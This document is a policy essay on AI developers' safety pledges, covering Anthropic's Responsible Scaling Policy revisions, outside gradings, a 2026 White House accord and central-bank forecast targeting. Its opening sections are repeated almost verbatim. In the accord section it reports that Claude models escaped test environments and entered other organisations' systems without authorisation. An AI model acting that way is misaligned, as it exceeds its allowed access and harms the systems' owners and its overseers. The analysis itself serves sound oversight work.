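# Forecast-Based Safety Commitments for Frontier AI Developers

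## What AI developers have pledged, and what went wrong

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Since 2023 they have made voluntary promises about how they will keep these systems from causing a catastrophe, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. A forecast-based safety commitment would be a new kind of promise. The developer would promise to act so that an independent forecast of a named harm stays below a stated limit, much as a central bank sets interest rates to keep forecast inflation at its target. The question is whether all or part of this design would work for an AI company.

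### Four kinds of pledge

An outcome promise is a promise that a stated harm will not happen or that the developer will keep risk low. For example, a developer might promise, "Our models will not help anyone make a nerve agent."

A process pledge is a promise to carry out stated procedures, such as tests, reports or audits, whatever the result. An example is "We will hire an outside auditor by the end of the year."

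An if-then commitment is a promise to have stated safeguards in place once a model turns out to have a stated capability. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, it will not release the model until its filters reliably block such requests.

A forecast-based commitment is a promise to act so that an independent forecast of a stated harm stays below a stated limit. For example, a developer might promise, "If an outside panel puts the chance of a mass-casualty chemical attack using our models next year above one in a thousand, we will hold back new releases until the figure falls back to that level or below."

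The practical difference is who can tell that the developer has broken its word, and when. Everyone can see that an outcome promise has been broken, but only after the harm. This is a poor test for rare disasters, since a reckless company can go years without an accident. Outsiders can easily check a process pledge, but a company can complete every step while the danger grows. An if-then commitment requires safeguards before anyone gets hurt, but only if someone determines that the model has the capability in question. At Anthropic, the company itself has made that determination. No AI company appears to have made a forecast-based commitment. The closest thing to a design for one is a proposal that Abaluck published in June 2026.

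### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic's case is the best documented. The company keeps a dated log of changes to its policy, and the person who led the biggest rewrite has explained at length why he wanted it.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) traces the idea to 2023, when Karnofsky developed it with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A company would state that it was unsafe to train a model with a certain capability until certain protections were in place. It would then work hard on the protections to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of its own public standard. Karnofsky writes that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's first post on the subject described an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer could carry on if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous,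 had exhausted other remedies, and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic introduced its version on 19 September 2023. By October 2024, version 2.0 paired "capability thresholds" with "required safeguards". A threshold described something a model might be able to do, such as giving substantial help to people making chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards came in grades called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 combines defences against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse). Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Read literally, this if-then commitment required Anthropic to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did.

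The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers the first version through version 3.4, shows that the company repeatedly changed its commitments. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead asked its staff to make a general case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, and turned a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but no automatic safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and in the same month it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time.

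Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are decent. On insiders, it argued that the weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. Still, it would have been hard to hold the company to the 2023 text because the company itself kept changing it.

Anthropic's admitted breaches of its safety policy were small. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists a round of evaluations that it finished three days late, some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and a set of tests that it had not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Deciding whether a model had reached a capability threshold was a harder problem. On 10 February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold called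 AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In the same notice it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

### What version 3 changed

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic kept a set of capability thresholds but turned the safeguards for each one into recommendations for the whole industry. The policy lists these alongside what the company plans to do by itself. In version 3.4, from July 2026, the recommendations and Anthropic's own plans differ most for AI systems that can automate AI research. The policy recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that not even a top-tier state could cause catastrophe by using or stealing the model, and that not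 even the developer's own chief executive could misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development activity, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at attacking its own safeguards. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide recommendations, citing a collective action problem in which, if one careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

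Anthropic replaced the implied pause with several new measures. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. Anthropic describes these as public goals against which it will grade itself, and says they are not "hard commitments". Its promise to publish the Roadmap and report on it is a process pledge, but its aim of reaching the goals is weaker than any of the four types.

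Risk Reports are process pledges too. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report covering its models' capabilities, the protections in force, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose the same risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve.

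External review is the part of the policy closest to an independent judgment of risk. The reviewers get an almost unredacted report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their opinion, including on the overall level of risk. But Anthropic has to commission a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. A bad review does not oblige Anthropic to do anything in particular. A separate outside check, roughly once a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures ("procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", as Anthropic puts it).

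Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has passed the automated-research threshold, and it has reworded that threshold twice since February. One test is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Under the July wording, a model would not pass the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress level. The company gives a defensible reason for this (it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement) and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The decision has much smaller consequences than it did under the old policy, but a company that would rather avoid a compulsory review still has a motive to conclude that its model has not reached the threshold.

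Anthropic still has some if-then commitments in an appendix. It promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. It expects that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds.

### Why Anthropic gave up the implied pause

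Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. His argument starts with the next safeguards Anthropic would have needed. Readers generally took the old policy to require the company to protect model weights against state-backed hackers once models became capable enough. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that such models would arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time without a pause that might last years, or restrictions with much the same effect. He cites the research institute RAND, which judged the highest level on its own security scale to be currently impossible to reach.

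The goals were therefore out of reach, which he says made them useless as motivation. The teams could try long shots, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement never came due. For jailbreaks, by contrast, the old policy had set a hard target that people could meet. He believes it got Anthropic to a level of robustness that it would not have reached otherwise, because work across many departments now had a public goal. He isn't sure the result was worth all the effort. A commenter who wrote a long reply to his post is more critical, estimating that any current model can be jailbroken with about ten hours of effort, but admits to having spent little time on the question.

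A defender of the old policy could answer that a developer should pause precisely when it cannot reach the required safeguards. Karnofsky replies that pausing alone helps only if other developers also stop or the shock moves governments to act, and he expects neither. He points to a long "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its model is safe but nobody can yet show that it is dangerous. His evidence comes from Anthropic, which switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work that included a large randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that halted at the start of that period would have seemed to be sounding a false alarm, and that its rivals would have found it easier to raise money and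 recruit.

The last part of the argument is that the threat of a pause puts pressure on the people who assess the models. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, their employer would have to stop or slow down, which would set the company back badly and, in Karnofsky's view, do the public little good. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the protections were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. This is one insider's testimony, and he was defending a change he had led. But it is an awkward admission to make about his own employer, and it fits the company's remark about subjective assessments two weeks earlier. Outsiders would have trouble detecting the effect, since a close call swayed by pressure looks the same on paper as one that wasn't.

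His remedy was a Risk Report in which staff only have to describe the risk. He expects them to be more honest when a finding of high risk doesn't automatically trigger a shutdown.

Karnofsky acknowledges the problem with this remedy himself: "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing." A company could adopt the same policy, publish thin reports and easy goals, and still comply fully. He replies that outsiders can compare different companies' documents, and that a good report from one puts pressure on the rest. He grants that the amount of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI in general. He also doubts that any frontier company would ever have paused for long because a policy required it, so he thinks little is lost by dropping the pretence.

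A critic replying to Karnofsky's post calls the change a meaningful breach of promise. Anthropic employees had told this critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to the thresholds. The critic had warned them that security against state hackers was unattainable and that Anthropic would rewrite the requirement before having to meet it. Employees dismissed the warning, which came true. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

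His diagnosis seems right to me in substance and his cure incomplete.

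## What AI developers have pledged, and what went wrong

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Since 2023 they have made voluntary promises about how they will keep those systems from causing a catastrophe, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. A forecast-based safety commitment would be a new kind of promise. The developer would promise to act so that an independent forecast of a named harm stays below a stated limit, much as a central bank sets interest rates to keep forecast inflation at its target. The question is whether all or part of that design would work for an AI company.

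### Four kinds of pledge

An outcome promise is a promise that a stated harm will not happen or that the developer will keep risk low. An example is "Our models will not help anyone make a nerve agent."

A process pledge is a promise to carry out stated procedures, such as tests, reports or audits, whatever the result. An example is "We will hire an outside auditor by the end of the year."

An if-then commitment is a promise to have specified safeguards in place once a model turns out to have a specified capability. For example, a developer might pledge, "If a model can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, we will not release it until our filters reliably block such requests."

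A forecast-based commitment is a promise to act so that an independent forecast of a stated harm stays below a stated limit. For example, a developer could pledge, "If an outside panel puts the chance of a mass-casualty chemical attack using our models next year above one in a thousand, we will hold back new releases until the figure falls."

These kinds of commitment differ in who can tell that a developer has broken its word, and when. Everyone can see that an outcome promise has been broken, but only after the harm. That makes it a poor test for rare disasters, since a reckless company can go years without an accident. Outsiders can easily check a process pledge, but a company can complete every step while the danger grows. An if-then commitment calls for safeguards before anyone gets hurt, but only if someone decides that the model has the capability in question, and at Anthropic the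 company itself has made that decision. No AI company appears to have made a forecast-based commitment. The closest thing to a design for one is a proposal that Abaluck published in June 2026.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic's policy is unusually well documented. The company keeps a dated log of changes, and the person who led the biggest rewrite has explained at length why he wanted it.

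In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) traces the idea to 2023, when he developed it with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A company would state that it was unsafe to train a model with a certain capability until certain protections were in place. It would then work hard on the protections, because falling short of its own public standard would be embarrassing. He writes that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's first post about the idea described an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer could carry on if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other remedies, and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

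Anthropic introduced its version on 19 September 2023. Version 2.0, in place by October 2024, paired "capability thresholds" with "required safeguards". A threshold described something a model might be able to do, such as give substantial help to people making chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards were graded by AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 combines defences against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse). Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Read literally, this if-then commitment required Anthropic to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did.

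Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed repeatedly, and its changelog runs from the first version to version 3.4. In October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead asked its staff to make a general case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also turned a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but no automatic safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and it activated its ASL-3 protections the same month.

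Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are sound. For the change concerning insiders, it argued that the weapons threat it was worried about required many people to have access to a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. Still, it would have been hard to hold the company to the 2023 text, because the commitments kept changing and Anthropic decided how.

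The breaches Anthropic has admitted were small. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists a round of evaluations finished three days late, some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and a set of tests not designed to establish the policy's safety margin. Deciding whether a model had reached a capability threshold was harder. On 10 February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, which is roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In the same notice, published two weeks before it replaced the policy, it admitted that ruling out this threshold with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

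### What version 3 changed

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic kept a set of capability thresholds but turned the safeguards for each threshold into recommendations for the whole industry. Alongside them, it lists what it plans to do on its own. In version 3.4, from July 2026, the recommendations and Anthropic's plans differ most for AI systems that can automate AI research. The industry recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that not even a top-tier state could cause catastrophe by using or stealing the model, and that not even the developer's own chief executive could misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development activity, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at attacking its own safeguards. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we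 cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cites a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one careful developer stops.

Anthropic replaced the implied pause with several new measures. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. Anthropic describes these as public goals against which it will grade itself, and says they are not "hard commitments". It has made a process pledge to publish the Roadmap and report on it, but its stated aim of reaching the goals is weaker than any of the four types of pledge.

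Risk Reports are process pledges too. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes an account of its models' capabilities, the protections in force, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. If Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose the same risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve.

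External review is the part of the policy closest to an independent judgment of risk. The reviewers get an almost unredacted report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their opinion, including on the overall level of risk. But Anthropic must commission a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. A bad review does not oblige the company to do anything in particular. Anthropic specifies that a separate outside check, roughly once a year, will look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

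Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has passed the automated-research threshold, and it has reworded that threshold twice since February. One test is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Under the July wording, a model would not pass the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace unchanged. The company gives a defensible reason, which is that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The decision has much smaller consequences than it did under the old policy, but a company that would rather avoid a compulsory review still has a motive to conclude that its model has not passed the threshold.

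Some if-then commitments remain in an appendix. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

### Why Anthropic gave up the implied pause

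Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. His argument starts with the safeguards Anthropic would have needed next. Readers of the old policy generally took it to require the company to protect model weights against state-backed hackers once models became capable enough. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without a pause that might last years, or restrictions with much the same effect. He cites the research institute RAND, which judged its highest grade of security to be currently impossible.

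The goals were therefore out of reach, which in his account made them useless as motivation. The teams could try long shots, or they could improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement never took effect. For jailbreaks, by contrast, the old policy had set a difficult but achievable target. He believes this got Anthropic to a level of robustness it would not have reached otherwise, because it gave work across many departments a public goal. He isn't sure the result was worth all the effort. A commenter on his post is harsher, estimating that basically any model can be jailbroken with about ten hours of effort, but admits to having spent little time on the question.

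A defender of the old policy could argue that a developer should pause precisely when a required safeguard is out of reach. Karnofsky responds that a pause by one developer helps only if others also stop or the shock moves governments to act, and he expects neither. He points to a "grey zone", which arises because a developer loses the ability to show that its model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. His evidence is that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a well-funded randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company that halted at the start of that period would have seemed to be raising a false alarm, and that its rivals would have found it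 easier to raise money and recruit.

The last part of the argument is that the threat of a pause puts pressure on the people who assess the models. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, their employer would have to stop or slow down, at great cost and, in Karnofsky's view, with little public benefit. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the protections were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. This is one insider's testimony, and he was defending a change he had led. But it is an awkward admission about his own employer, and it fits with the company's remark about subjective assessments two weeks earlier. Outsiders would have trouble detecting the effect, since a written assessment would look the same whether or not pressure had influenced a close call.

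His remedy was to separate the finding from the penalty. Staff who write a Risk Report only have to describe the risk, and he expects them to be more honest when a pessimistic conclusion doesn't automatically lead to a shutdown.

Karnofsky acknowledges the problem with this remedy: "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing." A company could adopt the same policy, publish thin reports, set easy goals, and still comply fully. He replies that outsiders can compare different companies' documents, and that a good report from one company puts pressure on the rest. He grants that the amount of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI in general. He also doubts that any frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy, so he thinks little is lost by admitting it.

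A critic replying to Karnofsky's post calls the change a meaningful breach of promise. Anthropic employees had told the critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic had also warned them that security against state hackers was unattainable and that Anthropic would rewrite the requirement before having to meet it. Employees dismissed the warning, but it came true. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

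Karnofsky's account of the problem is more convincing than his solution. The pressure arose because the same company made the assessment and bore the consequences of the result. Anthropic responded by removing most of those consequences. It could also have given the assessment to someone else, but it has done so only partly, using reviewers who comment but do not decide.

### How outsiders have graded the pledges

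Other companies have published similar frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The median score was 18%, though that might only reflect strict scoring. Their other figure is more informative, because it shows that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only just over half.

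That study graded what companies had written down, while *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked at conduct. It scored sixteen signatories on what each had publicly disclosed about keeping the eight commitments that companies gave the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and most of the companies scored zero. Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy, since a firm with excellent security has reasons not to describe it, but outsiders still get little assurance from a promise they cannot check.

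A perfect score in either study also wouldn't measure how likely a disaster is. The examiners counted procedures and disclosures because the companies had promised little else that anyone could count.

### The White House accord of 2026

The next pledges came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an independent external auditor that also checks them, and a committee of independent directors that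 receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems the auditors find.

The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The article also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

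The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five dates.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Type of pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Process |
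| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Process |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Process |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Process, unless the standards turn out to name a capability or a level of risk |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Process, and only an aim |

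As Stan points out, nothing fixes a date by which the auditors must finish their work.

The September accord did contain one promise about outcomes, that the companies would ensure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Three signatories had recently disclosed that this had already happened. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta reported testing incidents of their own. By December the promise was weaker. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promise that by the deadline they will have a process for introducing controls meant to keep models out of other people's systems. The controls are to monitor alignment around certain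 "critical areas", a phrase not yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting.

If all six companies meet every date, each will have a safety team, an auditor, some standards and a board committee by February. The auditor can report whether the controls work as the company designed them, and the directors can insist on repairs. But the accord does not require anyone to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and no signatory has named a level of risk at which it would hold back a model.

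A forecast-based commitment is meant to supply both the estimate and the limit. A forecaster outside the developer's control would estimate the probability of a named harm given the developer's plans, and the developer would have to change those plans if the estimate exceeded an agreed figure. The judgment would no longer be made by people whose employer stands to lose from an unfavorable answer. It could also be made in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can prove that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. If the forecaster put the chance of the harm at 2% and the company had promised to keep it under 1%, the company would have to change its plans without proof that the model was dangerous.

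## How central banks target a forecast

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, and in many countries its main task is to keep inflation near a fixed figure, often 2% a year. This is hard partly because the bank has a motive to break a promise of low inflation once people believe it. Its decisions also take a year or two to affect prices, so today's inflation is poor evidence of whether today's interest rate is right. Many central banks have responded with forecast targeting, which means setting the interest rate so that forecast inflation, usually about two years ahead, equals the target. This addresses the delay directly but weakens the motive to break the promise only indirectly, by letting outsiders catch a broken promise sooner.

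### Why a central bank might break its promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the temptation with a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people believed a government's announcement that it would never pay for dams there, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer paying for dams to letting the houses flood. So they build on the flood plain, and the government pays for the dams.

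Economists call this time inconsistency because the best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. The government in the example thinks ahead and makes the best choice at every step, but it still ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind.

Promises of low inflation have the same weakness. Firms and workers agree on prices and wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation then turns out higher, firms hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, worked out where this leads. In their model, unemployment $U$ falls below its natural rate $U^n$ when inflation $\pi$ exceeds the inflation that people expected, $\pi^e$:

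$$U = U^n - \alpha(\pi - \pi^e)$$

The policymaker chooses inflation to minimise a cost that rises with inflation and with the distance between unemployment and a desired level, $kU^n$:

$$Z = a(U - kU^n)^2 + b\pi^2$$

The desired unemployment rate is below the natural rate ($k$ is less than one) because taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below its ideal level.

Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 6%, the policymaker wants 4%, and $\alpha$, $a$ and $b$ all equal one. If people expect zero inflation and get it, unemployment stays at 6% and the loss is 2² = 4. But if people expect zero and the policymaker produces 1% inflation, unemployment drops to 5% and the loss falls to 1 + 1 = 2. The public can work this out too, so it won't expect zero. If it expects 1%, the policymaker's best reply is 1.5%, and expectations keep rising until they reach 2%, where the policymaker gains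 nothing from a further surprise. Unemployment is then back at 6%, inflation is 2%, and the loss is 8, twice what it would have been if the policymaker had been able to keep a promise of zero inflation. In general, inflation settles at $\frac{a\alpha}{b}(1-k)U^n$ and unemployment stays at the natural rate.

The policymaker in this model wants exactly what the public wants, so appointing someone with better intentions would not help. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for the pair's Nobel prize, this work shifted economists' attention from individual decisions to the design of institutions. The Academy also traces the central-bank reforms of the early 1990s to it. How much those reforms improved the banks' credibility is a separate, empirical question.

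A promise can have some force even if no law enforces it. In a second 1983 paper, Barro and Gordon modeled a policymaker who would lose reputation by breaking a promise of low inflation. Fear of that loss was enough to sustain some low-inflation rules, though generally not the ideal one, so outcomes were better than with no commitment but worse than with a binding rule.

Anthropic's first scaling policy relied on a similar fear of public embarrassment. A developer also faces a similar temptation to break its promise. It earns trust when it promises to pause, but it has to pause only when a model crosses the threshold. By then the pause looks expensive, and the developer has already benefited from the trust.

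### Why the bank looks two years ahead

Interest rates affect inflation slowly, mainly by changing how much people spend. According to Svensson's *Monetary Policy and Real Stabilization* (2003), when a central bank raises its rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and output falls within about a year. Roughly a year later, firms facing weaker demand raise their prices more slowly. Some effects arrive sooner, because a higher rate tends to strengthen the currency and make imports cheaper. Svensson treats these lags as very rough rules of thumb, but inflation this year still mostly reflects decisions from a year or two ago, along with everything that has happened to the economy since.

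Svensson built a small model of this problem in 1997, and Svensson (2003), in *What Is Wrong with Taylor Rules?*, uses a close variant. In the 1997 version, one period is about a year. The first equation describes inflation:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \phi y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Next year's inflation equals this year's, plus an effect from this year's output gap $y_t$, plus a shock $\varepsilon$ that nobody can foresee. The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain. The second equation describes the gap itself:

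$$y_{t+1} = \rho y_t - \gamma(r_t - \bar r) + \eta_{t+1}$$

Part of this year's gap persists into next year. A real interest rate $r_t$ above its average $\bar r$ shrinks the gap, and $\eta$ is another unforeseeable shock. The real rate is the bank's interest rate $i_t$ minus the inflation people expect over the coming year.

Today's interest rate therefore changes next year's output gap, which changes inflation the year after. The bank can do nothing about next year's inflation. The earliest inflation it can influence is two years away, so a bank that cares only about inflation should choose the rate at which its two-year forecast equals the target $\pi^*$:

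$$\pi_{t+2|t} = \pi^*$$

The subscript means "for year $t+2$, as seen from year $t$". Putting the two equations together and solving for the real rate gives

$$r_t - \bar r = \frac{\pi_{t+1|t} - \pi^*}{\phi\gamma} + \frac{\rho}{\gamma}y_t, \qquad \text{where } \pi_{t+1|t} = \pi_t + \phi y_t$$

The bank reacts to output even though it cares only about inflation, because output helps to predict inflation.

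### A worked example

Let the effect of output on inflation ($\phi$) be 0.5, the persistence of output ($\rho$) 0.5, and the effect of the real interest rate on output ($\gamma$) 0.8. Inflation is 2.5%, the output gap is 0.5%, and the target is 2%.

Inflation next year will be 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75%, whatever the bank does. To bring inflation to 2% the year after, the bank needs an output gap of −1.5% next year, since 2.75 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 2. Without action by the bank, the gap would shrink to 0.25%, so the bank has to lower it by another 1.75 points. This requires a real interest rate 1.75 / 0.8 ≈ 2.19 points above average. If the average real rate is 2%, the bank sets its interest rate at 2 + 2.19 + 2.75, or about 6.9%.

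Now suppose that an oil shortage in the second year adds one point to inflation, which comes out at 3%. The result would have been the same if the shortage had struck in the first year, because by the time the bank saw it, a change in the interest rate would have come too late to affect inflation in the second. In the model, the miss always equals the shocks that arrive after the decision:

$$\pi_{t+2} - \pi_{t+2|t} = \varepsilon_{t+1} + \phi\eta_{t+1} + \varepsilon_{t+2}$$

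The bank missed its goal but still followed its rule, since anyone who checked the two-year forecast on the day of the decision would have found it at 2%.

A careless bank can also hit its target by luck. If it left the real rate at its average, its two-year forecast would be 2.875%. Inflation would still land on 2% if oil prices fell enough, and someone who looked only at the result would wrongly praise the bank. Promises about AI outcomes have the same flaw, because a careless developer can keep them by luck.

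All this assumes that the forecast was sound. A bank with a bad model can also miss its target and blame the oil price, and outsiders can't tell from a single miss whether the model or the oil price was at fault. They need a series of forecasts and outcomes. Economists still argue over how much of the inflation of 2021 and 2022 was bad luck.

### Returning to the target slowly

The bank in the example pushed the economy from slightly above its sustainable level to 1.5% below it in a single year, to remove half a point of excess inflation. Few governments would thank it. Svensson calls this policy strict inflation targeting and thinks it would do harm in practice. Real central banks practise flexible inflation targeting, which also gives some weight to keeping output steady. Economists usually describe such a bank as minimising the sum, over current and future years, of

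$$L_t = (\pi_t - \pi^*)^2 + \lambda y_t^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on output. In Svensson's model, the best policy is then to close only part of the inflation gap each year:

$$\pi_{t+2|t} - \pi^* = c\,(\pi_{t+1|t} - \pi^*)$$

The fraction $c$ is zero when the bank cares only about inflation, and approaches one as the weight on output grows. With the numbers above, and a bank that counts future years as much as the present one, a weight of $\lambda$ = 0.5 makes $c$ exactly one half. The bank then sets the real rate only 1.25 points above average. The two policies lead to the following forecasts.

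| Year | Inflation, strict | Output gap, strict | Inflation, flexible | Output gap, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.50% | 0.50% | 2.50% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 2.75% | −1.50% | 2.75% | −0.75% |
| 2 | 2.00% | 0.00% | 2.38% | −0.38% |
| 3 | 2.00% | 0.00% | 2.19% | −0.19% |

Flexibility makes the bank harder to check. An outsider who sees a two-year forecast of 2.38% can't tell whether the bank is returning inflation to target at a sensible pace or has stopped trying, unless the bank has said how much weight it puts on output. In *Further Developments of Inflation Targeting*, Svensson (2005) complains that most banks publish their inflation target but stay vague about this weight. He wants the committee that sets interest rates to vote on a value for $\lambda$ and eventually publish it. The economist Frederic Mishkin had objected that committee members would find it hard to specify a value,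 let alone agree on one. Svensson replies that members could find their own weights by choosing between sample forecasts, and that a majority vote would then select the middle member's figure.

An AI developer would likewise have to say how quickly it would bring forecast risk back down if it rose above the limit, because a promise to do so means little without a timeframe.

### Targeting rules and instrument rules

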